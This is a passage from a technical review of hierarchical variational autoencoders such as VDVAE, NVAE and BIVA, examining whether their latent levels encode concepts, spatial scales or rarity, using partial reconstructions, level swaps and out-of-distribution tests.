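| Dataset | KL in the top groups, per pixel value | Error, ordinary training | Error, trained for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.0168 | 0.0200 | 0.0063 |
| CelebA | 0.0142 | 0.0274 | 0.0128 |
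| Bedrooms | 0.0187 | 0.0611 | 0.0339 |

The top groups of an ordinary VDVAE therefore summarise the image much less well than they could with the same amount of information. The second model's KL was slightly lower on all three datasets, so extra information doesn't explain the difference.

This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the scale reading. Large, smooth patterns account for most of the variation in pixel values, so top groups that encoded only those patterns should come close to the minimum error. One possible explanation is that the top groups also encode properties that reduce the bits needed for the lower groups without determining any pixel's value. If they encode that a photograph is grainy, for instance, the priors below can widen to allow for grain everywhere. That could save thousands of bits without changing the squared error. Another possible explanation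 is poor optimisation, since the top groups contribute so little to the loss that training may never tune them well. The error scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Bits that nobody sees

In these models, a level's effect on the picture is a poor guide to how much information it carries. Child trained four 48-layer networks on 32×32 ImageNet, each with the layers distributed differently across the grids. With 10 layers on each of the four larger grids and 8 on the 1×1 grid, the score was 3.98 bits per dimension. Progressively moving layers to the larger grids improved it to 3.97, 3.96 and finally 3.95, with 16 layers on each of the two largest grids and only 2 on the 1×1 grid. Child infers that global features may account for less of the information than local detail and texture.

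The inference is probably right, but the experiment shows where extra layers help, which is not quite the same as where the bits are. Adding layers also stops helping at some point. On the same dataset, Hazami and colleagues scored 3.58 with 16 layers on the 32×32 grid and the same with 25. A network with 41 layers on that grid, and fewer on the middle grids, scored 3.59.

Hazami and colleagues also removed the full-resolution layers from a CIFAR-10 model. The score worsened from 2.87 to 2.96 bits per dimension, an increase of about 276 bits for each 32×32 image. But they report that these layers have barely any visible effect, because they mostly model noise in the pixels.

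Hazami and colleagues also studied this question at the level of individual latent variables, using a pruning experiment. They computed the average KL of each variable in a face model and replaced the encoder's posterior with the prior wherever the KL fell below a threshold. The table gives the results in bits per dimension.

| Posteriors kept | Total | Reconstruction term | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
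| 100% | 2.17 | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| 4% | 2.18 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| 3% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 2.5% | 2.43 | 1.16 | 1.27 |

The paper's text gives the dataset as CelebA HQ, but the table caption gives it as FFHQ with full colour depth. The caption must be right, because the paper's main results list 2.17 for FFHQ and 1.35 for CelebA HQ.

When Hazami and colleagues kept only 3% of the variables, they could not tell the reconstructions from the full ones by eye. The rise of 0.03 bits per dimension still comes to about 5,900 bits per photograph. Below 3%, the score quickly gets much worse. The KL term also rises, even though fewer variables contribute to it, probably because the remaining variables have to correct for random values above them.

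This 3% and the 1% in Child's experiment refer to variables chosen in different ways. Child kept every variable up to a certain grid resolution, including those that carry no information. Hazami and colleagues kept the variables with the highest KL, whatever their grid. If the pruned model has the same layout as the table of layers above, all the grids up to 16×16 together hold only 1.05% of the variables. Even if all of those survived, nearly two thirds of the surviving 3% would have to lie on the 32×32 grid or finer grids. The pruning experiment shows that most variables are unused, but not whether the used ones determine layout or skin texture.

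Some of the information the variables carry has little to do with faces. Rounding colours to 32 levels leaves visible bands in smooth areas such as foreheads and skies. When Hazami and colleagues removed a limit on how sharp the output distribution could be, their score on the rounded FFHQ photographs improved from 0.60 to 0.53 bits per dimension, or almost 14,000 fewer bits per face. They attribute the improvement to better compression of the bands. The change made no difference to the score at full colour depth. Child's score of 0.61 on the same rounded photographs presumably includes a similar number of extra bits for the bands.

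### Moving the emphasis towards structure

The targets that Luhman and Luhman (2022) set for each group's KL, described earlier, gave more of the layers to the first few bits of an image without changing the likelihood. Another change in the same paper had a larger effect. VDVAE's output layer is scored on the exact value of every pixel, so the latent variables have to account for differences of one grey level that nobody can see. Luhman and Luhman instead trained the output to match a version of each pixel blurred by about three grey levels out of 255. On CIFAR-10, the information in the latent variables fell from 1.67 to 0.64 bits per dimension and reconstructions looked about as accurate as before, so more than half of the information in the original latent variables had no visible effect.

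This output layer alone reduced the Fréchet inception distance from 40.66 to 27.49, and adding the KL targets reduced it further to 20.82. The likelihood became much worse, going from 3.10 to 4.39 bits per dimension, because the model is no longer designed to predict exact values.

They also made partial reconstructions by taking latent groups from the encoder up to a fixed number of bits, instead of up to a given grid, and sampling the rest. Between 0.025 and 0.1 bits per dimension, or roughly 77 to 307 bits for a CIFAR-10 image, the new output layer greatly reduced the error, so changing the last step of the generator affected how much the first few hundred bits reveal about the picture.

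Luhman and Luhman (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Synthesis With Deep VAEs In Latent Space*, removed fine detail from images before modelling them with a hierarchical VAE. A separate autoencoder first compresses a 256×256 photograph to a 32×32 grid of features, and the VAE learns to generate those features. On photographs of churches, the Fréchet inception distance was 7.89, against 44.36 for a VAE trained on pixels for about the same time. Part of the gain may come from the autoencoder's decoder, an off-the-shelf model already trained to produce sharp, realistic images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping detail.

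Luhman and Luhman also examined the top of the hierarchy in the church model. Its first two groups each have a 1×1 grid with 16 variables, and in each group one variable holds most of the information. They varied those two variables while keeping the random numbers for all the others fixed. One made the churches more or less intricate, and the other changed the vividness and range of colours. The structure of the building stayed roughly the same, so they conclude that later groups encode it.

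*Iterative Amortized Hierarchical VAE* describes the first 1×1 variables as often representing the lowest spatial frequency, which is the average over the whole image. Colour fits this description, but intricacy does not, because a carved façade and a plain one can have the same average colour. Intricacy is a property a person could name, and it describes the fine detail of the picture as a whole, much like the graininess that might explain Shu and Ermon's result.

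The stability of the buildings is weaker evidence because this model uses a fixed standard normal prior for every group. The lower variables therefore kept exactly the same values while the top two changed. In VDVAE, the lower priors depend on the groups above, so changing the top groups would also shift those priors.

Luhman and Luhman used the same model to extend photographs sideways. They kept the 1×1 values, doubled the width of every larger grid and filled the new cells with fresh noise. The added scenery often joined the original smoothly, although the original part sometimes changed slightly. Variables on the larger grids seem to affect mostly their own part of the picture, as the scale reading implies, while the 1×1 values affect all of it.

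### When the top levels are empty

None of these divisions is guaranteed, because the larger grids can encode coarse patterns as well as fine ones. *Iterative Amortized Hierarchical VAE* notes that a full-resolution group can represent anything from the average colour to pixel noise, so the order from coarse to fine is only implicit. Zhao and colleagues argued in 2017 that the lowest group can be enough on its own, but Child replies that recovering images from it could take unacceptably long.

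Child's 73-layer ImageNet networks, described earlier, show how far the division between layers can shift. The first 13 layers were empty in the network with learned upsampling, and the first 45 were empty in the one without residual connections. In the 78-layer ImageNet model, layer 45 is on the full 32×32 grid. If the network without residual connections distributed its layers across grids in a similar way, all its smaller grids were empty, and the largest grid had to encode the image's layout as well as its texture. A partial reconstruction from that network's first 45 layers would have been unrelated to the original photograph.

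A likely reason is that residual connections and plain copying pass an upper group's contribution down the network almost unchanged. A learned upsampling layer starts with random weights, so it scrambles that contribution early in training, when the lower groups can already get all the necessary information from the encoder. The network without residual connections also had the highest loss of those compared, so using the upper groups does improve the likelihood, but training doesn't always produce a network that uses them.

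Hazami and colleagues put trainable layers at the points where their model changes grid size and saw no collapse. This conflicts with Child's result less than it seems to, because their trainable layers only adjust the number of channels. Their model still enlarges the grid by plain copying, whereas Child's failing network learned the enlargement. Their code still includes NVAE's gradual introduction of the KL penalty, in case the top layers collapse on other datasets.

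Kuzina and Tomczak removed the uncertainty about what the top level encodes by fixing its content in advance. In their variant of VDVAE, the first latent variable is a compressed copy of the image's low frequencies, computed with the discrete cosine transform. This variable cannot collapse because the transform is not learned. The groups below it used their latent variables better than in the ordinary VDVAE, and generative quality did not drop.

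## BIVA: what disappears when lower levels fall back on the prior

Child's partial reconstructions show how much of a face survives when VDVAE samples its lower groups from the prior. Similar reconstructions from BIVA, a model that Maaløe and colleagues presented a year before NVAE and VDVAE appeared, also show what replaces the lost parts. This suggests an explanation of the hierarchy that involves neither concepts nor spatial scales.

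BIVA has 15 layers for 32×32 photographs and 20 for 64×64 faces. Its generator runs from top to bottom, and connections carry each layer's values to all the layers below. At every layer except the top one, BIVA splits the latent variables into two halves. The encoder samples one half on its way up from the image and the other on its way back down. The top layer therefore depends on values the encoder has already sampled below it, so its variables can be correlated. Maaløe and colleagues argue that the top layers need such correlations to extract high-level features.

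On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer ladder VAE with neither addition used only its lowest 7 layers and scored 3.60 bits per dimension. Adding the connections made every layer carry information and improved the score to 3.41. BIVA, which also samples on the way up, reached 3.12. A 29-layer network without the upward sampling scored 3.45, so BIVA's gain did not come from depth alone. All of BIVA's groups were active, so empty upper levels alone are unlikely to explain why features vanish from its faces.

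### From sunglasses to bare eyes

Maaløe and colleagues encoded face photographs from CelebA, kept the top 8 layers and sampled the rest from the prior. They repeated this with the top 6, 4, 3 and 2 layers, and then with the top layer alone. The fewer layers they kept, the more the faces could differ from the originals.

In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) describe how BIVA reconstructions change as more of the lower layers come from the prior. In one example, sunglasses turn into ordinary glasses and then disappear. In another, a long-haired man becomes a long-haired woman. Havtorn and colleagues conclude that the image moves towards a nearby mode, meaning a common kind of face in the training data. Ordinary glasses are more common than sunglasses, faces without glasses are more common than either, and long-haired women are more common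 than long-haired men.

The sunglasses are close to the test case proposed earlier for distinguishing concepts from spatial scales, and the result fits neither interpretation well. If the top levels encoded a person's attributes, the sunglasses should have remained. If the levels encoded spatial scales, the dark band across the eyes should have lasted longer than thin frames because it is the coarser pattern, but the dark lenses disappeared first. The long-haired man fits the scale interpretation better, since long hair covers more of the picture than most of the cues that make a face look male.

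Grid size cannot explain the order of the changes either, at least in the model that Maaløe and colleagues used. Its top layer has a 4×4 grid with one number per cell, and the nine layers below it all have 8×8 grids. Each step from keeping 8 layers to keeping one therefore resamples more layers with 8×8 grids. If the faces that Havtorn and colleagues describe come from this model and these settings, the sunglasses and then the glasses disappeared as more of these 8×8 layers were resampled.

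### Rarity as a third explanation

These examples suggest that a level may encode an attribute, even a large and meaningful one, because it is improbable given the levels above. Suppose the upper levels encode long hair, and one in fifty long-haired people in the training set is a man. The lower levels then need 5.6 bits to record that a long-haired person is a man, but only 0.03 bits to record a woman. If nearly all short-haired people in the set are men, the lower levels need almost no bits to record that a short-haired person is a man. They therefore have to supply the attribute "male" only for the long-haired man, although it has the same meaning and involves similar parts of the face in both cases.

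BIVA's top layer for faces has only 16 numbers, and training also puts little pressure on the model to use them for rare attributes, because an attribute that few people have contributes very little to the average code length. Rare attributes are therefore more likely to be encoded in lower layers, though they can still be encoded at the top.

A partial reconstruction can also lose a rare attribute while keeping a common one, even if the upper levels contain equally strong evidence for both. Suppose the upper levels contain evidence that favours sunglasses by five to one, but only one training photograph has sunglasses for every twenty that don't. The combined odds are one to four, so an ideal prior would produce sunglasses in one sample out of five. With evidence of the same strength for an attribute that half the photographs share, it would produce that attribute in five samples out of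 six.

If this explanation is right, samples from the prior should sometimes include rare features, so a person photographed without glasses should occasionally gain them. A handful of pictures is too few to test this. Drawing a few hundred reconstructions of each photograph and counting how many have glasses would show whether the lower levels follow the frequencies in the training data or always produce the most common kind of face.

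To separate rarity from the other two explanations, one could retrain BIVA on a dataset in which half the people wear sunglasses, leaving the size and meaning of the sunglasses unchanged. If the sunglasses then survived with only the top few layers kept, they probably disappeared before because they were rare. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

### Digits that turn into clothing

Havtorn and colleagues also trained a three-level VAE on FashionMNIST, a set of 28×28 pictures of clothing, and then used it to encode handwritten digits from MNIST. The bottom level is a 14×14 grid with 8 numbers per cell, or 1,568 in all. The two levels above it are plain lists of 16 and 8 numbers.

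The model reconstructed the digits about as well as the clothing when the encoder supplied all three levels. When the prior supplied the lower levels, the digits increasingly came out as clothing. Havtorn and colleagues infer that the lowest latent variables hold features common to many kinds of picture, such as edges.

The good reconstructions support this inference. The clothing is weaker evidence about the upper levels, because the prior was trained only on clothing and would tend to produce it whatever the upper levels contained. A digit 1 might become a pair of trousers because the top level encoded a tall, narrow shape, or because this model generates trousers anyway.

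In a related test, Havtorn and colleagues trained one model on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, passed the same images through both encoders and measured how strongly their features correlated. The correlation was high in the early layers, which are closest to the image, and fell in the later ones. This fits the idea that low-level features are generic and high-level features depend on the training data. But the correlation could also fall because the two networks arrange the same information differently, especially in a short vector with no spatial grid to fix the order. Comparing two models trained on FashionMNIST from different random starting weights would show how much of the fall this explains, but the test included only models trained on different data.

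### A bound for the upper levels

Maaløe and colleagues turned partial reconstruction into a number. They count levels from the bottom, so the subscript >k below means all the levels above level k. The encoder supplies those levels and the prior supplies the k lowest:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\gt k}=\mathbb{E}_{q(z_{\gt k}|x)\,p(z_{\le k}|z_{\gt k})}\left[\log p(x|z)+\log\frac{p(z_{\gt k})}{q(z_{\gt k}|x)}\right]$$

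With k = 0, this is the ordinary training bound. For larger k, it penalizes only the information in the upper levels, because the lower levels take their values from the prior.

Comparing values of the bound shows how much of an image the upper levels retain. Havtorn and colleagues report these values, in bits per dimension, for the model trained on clothing.

| Levels taken from the encoder | Clothing | Digits |
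|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.420 | 0.317 |
| Top two (24 numbers) | 0.476 | 0.601 |
| Top one (8 numbers) | 0.579 | 0.881 |

The full model needs fewer bits for digits than for the clothing it was trained on. Without the encoder's values for the two lower levels, it needs about 125 more bits for a picture of clothing and about 442 more for a digit. The remaining eight numbers are enough to predict a garment fairly well, but they leave out most of what the model needs to draw a digit.

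On photographs, the bound is a poor measure of how much information the upper layers retain. Havtorn and colleagues also trained a 10-layer BIVA on CIFAR-10. When they sampled its three lowest layers from the prior, the bound on the test images was 37.3 bits per dimension, whereas an uncompressed pixel value takes only 8. The figure is this high because the model generates one particular sharp picture and assigns very low probability to the original pixel values wherever the edges or colours differ. The bound can therefore exceed 8 bits even when the upper layers retain information about the photograph.

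Havtorn and colleagues also show that the gap between the bound and the image's true log-likelihood is a KL divergence, which measures how poorly the latent values used for the reconstruction match those that would explain the image. The gap is therefore large when an image needs lower-level values that are improbable given its upper levels. Fine texture, a rare attribute, or a digit given to a model of clothing can all cause this, so we can't tell from the bound whether the cause is fine scale or rarity.

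### Whether "semantic" means more than "typical of the training set"

Havtorn and colleagues developed these measurements to detect images unlike the training data. Their score is the ordinary bound minus the bound for the upper levels. When they gave digits to the clothing model, the chance that a random digit was rated more foreign than a random garment was 0.268 with the ordinary bound and 0.964 with the score. They chose the k that worked best for each foreign dataset, which favours the score. Li, Wang and colleagues found that posterior collapse seriously limits this kind of detection (*Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE*). Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) showed with three-level models that the sizes of the levels also matter (*Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*). They fixed the total number of latent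 variables and made each level a set fraction of the size of the one below. Among the fractions they tried, detection was best at 0.75 for FashionMNIST, 0.5 for MNIST and 0.25 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, larger fractions put more information in the top level but made detection worse.

Both BIVA and the work by Havtorn and colleagues describe the upper levels as semantic. Successful detection is not enough to justify that description, because clothing differs from digits in stroke width, filled area and outline as well as in meaning. A level that encoded only which shapes were common in the training set could separate the two.

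Havtorn and colleagues' results on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, give a reason for doubt. The images are mostly white, which they thought made detection too easy, so they also tested copies with black and white reversed. Using only the bound for the clothing model's top level, the chance of ranking a character as more foreign than a garment was 1.000 for the originals and 0.557 for the reversed copies, where 0.5 is guessing. Reversing the brightness doesn't change which character an image shows, so the bound must have depended heavily on the background. The difference score was much more stable, at 1.000 and 0.954, but these results don't show whether it responds to the characters' identity or to their shapes.

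A stricter test would leave one class, such as bags, out of the training set and treat it as out-of-distribution. Bags would share the lighting, framing and background of the other pictures, so fewer irrelevant differences could affect the score. But bags have an unusual outline, so a harder test would leave out shirts and keep coats, since the two look more alike.

BIVA's best-known result with labels is an error of 0.83% in classifying MNIST digits after training with only 100 labelled examples. This result doesn't show what the levels learn without labels, because Maaløe and colleagues added a classifier and a variable for the digit's class to the model for that experiment.

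In *Uncertainty and the Medical Interview*, Havtorn (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that a model can match the distribution of images well without having useful latent variables, or the reverse, unless its architecture ties the two together. Maximising likelihood trains the model to match the distribution, but the usefulness of its latent variables depends on how it maps each image to them. Havtorn adds that researchers have made only limited efforts to test whether the representations in BIVA, NVAE and VDVAE are useful for other tasks.

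It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to NVAE and VDVAE. The clothing model infers its levels from the bottom up, and BIVA samples in both directions. NVAE and VDVAE sample only from the top down. Havtorn and colleagues suspect that the top level needs correlations with the levels below to learn semantic features. A purely top-down encoder infers the top level without those correlations. They note that the encoder's deterministic layers may be flexible enough to compensate, but leave the question open.

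## Swapping or resampling single levels

The experiments with NVAE, VDVAE and BIVA described so far mostly replace every level below a chosen point in the hierarchy. Finding out what a single level contributes requires changing only that level. Resampling it from the prior shows which features it can affect. Replacing its values with those from a second photograph is a stricter test, because it also shows whether that photograph's features carry over.

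StyleGAN makes this kind of swap easy. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes a generator that receives a separate style, a set of numbers, at each layer. Using face B's styles at some layers and face A's at the rest mixes the two faces. To prepare for such mixtures, the generator makes a set percentage of its training images from two random codes, switching from one to the other at a randomly chosen layer. In a test with up to four codes and random crossover points, networks trained this way performed much better than networks trained without mixing.

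NVAE and VDVAE lack this preparation, and a lower group's values from one face may be very improbable under another face's upper groups.

### Three ways to move a level

Suppose photograph A supplies the upper groups and photograph B supplies group l. The simplest procedure is to copy B's raw latent values. Another is to copy their standardised offset, which is how many standard deviations they lie from the mean that B's upper groups predicted, and apply it to A's prior:

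$$\epsilon_l^B=\frac{z_l^B-\mu_l(z_{\lt l}^B)}{\sigma_l(z_{\lt l}^B)},\qquad z_l^{\text{new}}=\mu_l(z_{\lt l}^A)+\sigma_l(z_{\lt l}^A)\,\epsilon_l^B$$

The investigator can also rerun the encoder on photograph B using A's upper groups, and draw the new values from q(z_l | A's upper groups, photograph B).

A model with one variable per level shows how much the results can differ. The lower variable z₂ has a normal prior with mean z₁ and standard deviation 0.5. Photograph A has z₁ = 2, and photograph B has z₁ = −1 and z₂ = −1.5. For re-inference, suppose that photograph B alone gives an estimate of z₂ = −1.5 with some margin of error, and that the encoder combines this evidence with A's prior optimally, weighting each by its precision.

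| Procedure | New z₂ in A | Standard deviations from A's prior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the raw value | −1.5 | −7 |
| Copy the standardised offset | 1.5 | −1 |
| Infer again, margin of error 0.1 | −1.37 (mean) | −6.7 |
| Infer again, margin of error 0.5 | 0.25 (mean) | −3.5 |
| Infer again, margin of error 2 | 1.79 (mean) | −0.4 |

At 7 standard deviations, the log density is 24.5 nats, or about 35 bits, below its peak. Copying the offset instead puts it only 0.5 nats below. A real group has hundreds or thousands of variables, so raw copying can easily give the generator inputs far outside its training range. Re-inference is close to raw copying when the photograph gives precise evidence, and close to resampling from A's prior when the evidence is vague.

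Raw copying transfers everything in a group, including what it repeats from the groups above, while offset copying transfers only what the group adds to them. Let z₁ be the brightness of a whole face and z₂ the brightness of the left cheek. Raw copying puts B's dark cheek on A's light face. Offset copying makes A's cheek slightly darker than the rest of A's face, just as B's cheek is slightly darker than the rest of B's face. Similarly, if B's upper groups already predict blond hair, B's lower offsets may contain no information about hair colour. The lower level could then appear to control hair colour under raw copying but not under offset copying, even with the same model and the same two photographs.

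Although the example doesn't show it, re-inference may not produce sensible lower groups when the photograph and upper groups are mismatched, because the encoder has only ever received photographs with their own upper groups. The adversarial experiment on NVAE by Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak is close to this procedure if the encoder supplied the lower groups of the reconstructions. An ideal encoder would have used those groups to bring the picture closer to the input, but the reconstruction resembled the face that the top groups matched.

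### What NVAE's corrections make easy

In *NVAE*, Vahdat and Kautz defined the posterior by its corrections to the prior, Δμ and Δσ, to stabilise training. If separate networks produce the prior and the posterior, the two distributions can drift far apart, and the KL term then causes a sharp update from which the model may not recover. A posterior defined by corrections moves with the prior unless the encoder changes those corrections.

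The same property makes it natural to copy offsets. The investigator computes Δμ and Δσ for photograph B and applies them to the μ and σ that follow from A's upper groups. But Δμ is in the units of the latent variable, so it isn't a standardised offset. In the example, a shift of −0.5 is one standard deviation for both photographs. If A's prior had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the same shift would put the new value at 1.5, five standard deviations below A's mean, whereas the standardised offset would put it at 1.9. The corrections also depend on B's upper groups, because the encoder computes them from those groups and the photograph together. VDVAE's priors are Gaussian too, so standardised offsets work there without this parameterisation.

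Swapping a middle level also shifts the priors of A's groups below it. Keeping those groups' raw values may make them improbable under the new priors, while keeping their offsets from the priors changes the values. The picture can therefore change in ways that the swapped level did not cause directly.

*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) separates these effects in a hierarchical VAE that also receives labels, such as a digit's class. The direct effect of changing a label is the change in the image when the latent variables stay fixed. The indirect effect comes only from the change in the latent variables that the new label would have caused, and the total effect includes both. The same distinction applies to swapping a level. Holding the lower raw values fixed gives the direct effect of the swap, and holding the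 lower offsets fixed gives its total effect. On handwritten digits, the total-effect images generally followed the requested change more faithfully but were more likely to lose the identity of the original.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also reuse random noise from the original image, but they measure it relative to the posterior, unlike the offset described above. A posterior's mean already contains the encoder's information about the photograph, so the noise around it is mostly sampling randomness. Copying that noise alone into another face would transfer almost nothing. They found that mixing the original posterior into the new distribution helped preserve identity.

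### Resampling with a better prior

NVAE's prior is poorly suited to testing its levels because it often draws values that the encoder would not produce. *Learning Latent Space Hierarchical EBM Diffusion Models* addresses this by keeping a trained NVAE fixed and adding an energy-based prior over the latent variables of all its layers. On 256×256 CelebA HQ faces, the Fréchet inception distance was 1.64 for NVAE's reconstructions and 30.25 for its ordinary samples. The new prior lowered the distance for samples to 8.78, compared with the 9.89 that Cui and colleagues had reached with an earlier energy-based prior on an NVAE.

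Both methods sample standardised offsets instead of raw values. According to the 2024 paper, this is because adding noise directly to the latent values would destroy the dependence between layers, whereas the offsets can become pure noise and still produce latent values that are consistent across layers.

As mentioned earlier, resampling this model's top layers changed gender and identity. Changing the lower layers altered low-level features such as hair colour and skin colour. *Learning Latent Space Hierarchical EBM Diffusion Models* acknowledges that a minority of features remain entangled across layers, but there is no count of them.

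The result for hair and skin fits poorly with the scale reading, as did the slight shift in hair colour when Vahdat and Kautz resampled NVAE's lowest scale. The two observations support each other less than results from unrelated generators would, because both models use NVAE's network to turn latent values into a face. The energy-based prior changes only how often each combination of those values occurs.

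A level that has little effect when resampled from the model's ordinary prior may still matter, because the effect can depend on the choice of prior. Cui and colleagues resampled levels of a BIVA trained on 64×64 CelebA faces. With BIVA's own prior, resampling the bottom and middle layers caused only minor changes. With an energy-based prior over the latent variables of the same trained model, they saw variation at different levels.

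*Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior* describes its procedure more exactly for handwritten digits. It trained a six-layer BIVA on MNIST and resampled the offsets of two layers at a time, keeping the other four layers' offsets fixed. Only resampling the top pair caused major changes in meaning. Given the CelebA result, some of the lower layers' inactivity may come from BIVA's prior.

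The sunglasses that disappear from BIVA's partial reconstructions also disappeared when Cui and colleagues replaced the lower layers with samples from the better-fitting energy-based prior. They again became ordinary glasses and then vanished. The poor fit of the Gaussian prior is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the loss. A prior that matches the training data more closely should make common faces more likely, as the explanation based on rarity predicts.

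*Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior* also combines resampling with a measurement, though in a different kind of hierarchical model. The model has four levels, each a plain vector, and was trained on photographs of house numbers. Resampling the top level changed the digit's identity and the general structure. Resampling the second level changed the shape of the same digit, the third changed the colours, and the bottom level changed the background light and shading. Classifiers trained on the levels also indicated that the top level encodes the digit's identity, with an accuracy of 86.63% from that level and at most 30.58% from any other.

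This is good evidence that a level can hold a concept. The bottom level controls background light, which tends to vary smoothly over a large area, so it isn't limited to small details. But these vectors have no grid, so the architecture didn't push the bottom level towards small details, whereas the grids in NVAE and VDVAE might.

### Swaps between two images

Few published experiments swap levels between two photographs in NVAE, VDVAE or their close successors. Luhman and Luhman did something similar, encoding two photographs of churches and blending the latent values of all levels in varying proportions. This produced plausible intermediate churches in their model with a standard normal prior for every group, but direct blending failed in models with a hierarchical prior because the blended values fell outside the priors. They suggest that converting the hierarchical prior to a standard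 normal one might solve this, but they did not test it. Blending after this conversion would amount to blending offsets.

In the one-variable example, blending would cause no problem. If A's z₂ equals its prior mean of 2, the halfway point is z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0.25, which is only half a standard deviation below the new mean. This works because the prior mean of z₂ is z₁. In a deep network, the prior mean is a complicated function of the groups above, so the average of two faces' values needn't be close to the mean for the averaged upper groups. Swapping is more disruptive than blending even in the simple case, because it puts the full difference between two photographs at a single boundary.

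Direct swaps have been done in smaller models. *Multi-Facet Clustering Variational Autoencoders* (2021) swaps the style or colour variables of two inputs and keeps the digit or shape variables, on MNIST, SVHN and a dataset of three-dimensional shapes. The digit keeps its form and takes on the other image's style. This shows that a VAE can learn separable sets of variables, but it is weak evidence about very deep VAEs, which have dozens of groups of variables that depend on one another.

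Other hierarchical generators offer results on faces:

| Work | Features that follow the upper levels | Features that follow the lower levels |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Latent Space Hierarchical EBM Diffusion Models* | Gender, identity | Hair colour, skin colour |
| *Hierarchical Adversarially Learned Inference* (2018) | Gender | Saturation, lip colour |
| *Hierarchical Diffusion Autoencoders and Disentangled Image Manipulation* (2023) | Pose, gender, face shape, glasses | Background, colour, lighting |
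| Hu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *RG-Flow* | Gender, expression, head angle, direction of light, hair colour, skin colour | One eye or one eyebrow |

*Hierarchical Adversarially Learned Inference* varied parts of a two-level code by multiplying them by factors from −3 to 3. The results for the diffusion autoencoder, which uses a diffusion model to generate an image from several codes, instead come from interpolating one level's code between two images.

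The upper levels control gender in all four models, but the levels that control hair colour, skin colour and lighting vary between models. The diffusion autoencoder comes closest to the earlier test with the man in sunglasses and the fading wall. Its high levels control glasses and its low levels control the background, as the concept reading predicts. Because it is a different kind of model, the result shows only that a hierarchy can be organised this way.

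### When colour and orientation trade places

RG-Flow explains one of the disagreements in the table, and Hu and colleagues also tested directly whether its levels correspond to meaning or to spatial extent. The model is a normalizing flow, which maps each image to latent variables through a reversible function, so it needs no approximate encoder. At each step, local transformations separate fine detail from a coarser image half as wide. The prior treats all latent variables as independent, so researchers can copy raw values between images without the dependence on upper groups that complicates swaps in NVAE, although unusual combinations may still produce odd images.

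To mix 32×32-pixel CelebA faces, Hu and colleagues took all levels at or above a threshold from one face and all lower levels from another. In one example, the upper levels came from a dark-haired woman's face and the lower levels from a blonde woman's. With the threshold at the highest level that visibly affects the picture, the result kept the dark-haired woman's hair colour and the direction of her face, but its eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth resembled the blonde woman's.

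They also made two artificial datasets of 100,000 images each, with 16 coloured ovals in every image. In the first dataset, the ovals in each image have almost the same colour but point in random directions. In the second, they point in the same direction but have different colours. In a model trained on the first dataset, changing a high-level variable changed the colour of the whole image, and changing a low-level variable rotated a single oval. In a model trained on the second, changing a high-level variable rotated all the ovals, and changing a low-level variable changed the colour of one.

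When the spatial extents of colour and orientation were swapped, the levels that encoded them swapped too. If each level encoded a type of attribute, colour would have stayed at the same level. This is clear evidence that RG-Flow's levels are organised by spatial scale, though the result partly follows from the model's design. A low-level variable in RG-Flow can affect only a limited patch of the picture, so it could never recolour every oval or a whole head of hair. NVAE's lowest scale has no such strict limit. Real NVP, a multi-scale flow without RG-Flow's strict locality, failed to learn the global and local features of the two datasets.

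### What a convincing swap would measure

A convincing experiment on NVAE or VDVAE would swap one level at a time across many pairs of photographs, and repeat each swap with raw values, standardised offsets and re-inference. It would also record how improbable the transferred values are under the recipient's prior. If a feature transfers only when the values lie many standard deviations from that prior's mean, the generator may be responding to inputs unlike those it was trained on.

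To test whether a level encodes identity, a face-recognition network can compare each result with both the recipient and the donor. Because aligned faces already resemble one another, the scores need reference points, such as the similarity between unrelated people and between two photographs of the same person. If swapping a level makes the result less like the recipient but no more like the donor, the level affects identity but does not encode it.

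Attribute classifiers can measure narrower features. For example, suppose the donor wears glasses and the recipient does not in each of 1,000 pairs. If a classifier detects glasses in 900 results after a swap of the top scale, 8×8, but in only about 20 after a swap of any other scale, the top scale carries glasses. If it detects them in 300 results after each of three different swaps, no single level does. The experiment should also score the same pairs for a large but unimportant feature, such as a background gradient, to distinguish whether a level encodes concepts or features of a particular size.

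Texture needs a separate measure, because neither kind of network necessarily responds to skin grain or strands of hair. One option is to compare the strength of fine patterns in small patches of the result with those in the donor and the recipient. *Swapping Autoencoder for Deep Image Manipulation* (2020) uses a trained network to compare textures. Its model splits an image into two codes, one of them for texture, and is trained to produce realistic images when the texture code comes from another image. A second network compares patches of the result with patches of the texture donor, and the generator is trained to make them indistinguishable to that network. An investigator could train such a network separately and apply it to NVAE's swaps, so that the generator is never optimized against it.

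De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use two checks that would also apply to swapping or resampling levels. First, they make no change and measure how much the resulting image still differs from the original. For a swap, this would mean using the same photograph as donor and recipient. Second, they use separately trained predictors to test whether the requested attribute appears in the result. On brain scans, after they randomly changed the sex label, the predictor's score for sex was 0.9905, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.172 lower before extra training that rewarded the model for obeying changed labels.

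Researchers found that a model can ignore a changed label even when it responds to labels in ordinary sampling, and a model could ignore a swapped level in the same way. If a donor's top scale encodes glasses but the recipient's lower scales still encode bare eyes, the lower scales may determine the output, and a single-level swap would miss information that the top scale contains. Swapping neighbouring levels together would reveal it. The oval datasets would help with the opposite problem, where a transfer looks meaningful only because facial features usually appear in the same places, since the datasets' makers decided in advance which property is global and which is local.

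## The variational ladder autoencoder and the argument that stacked levels need not learn features

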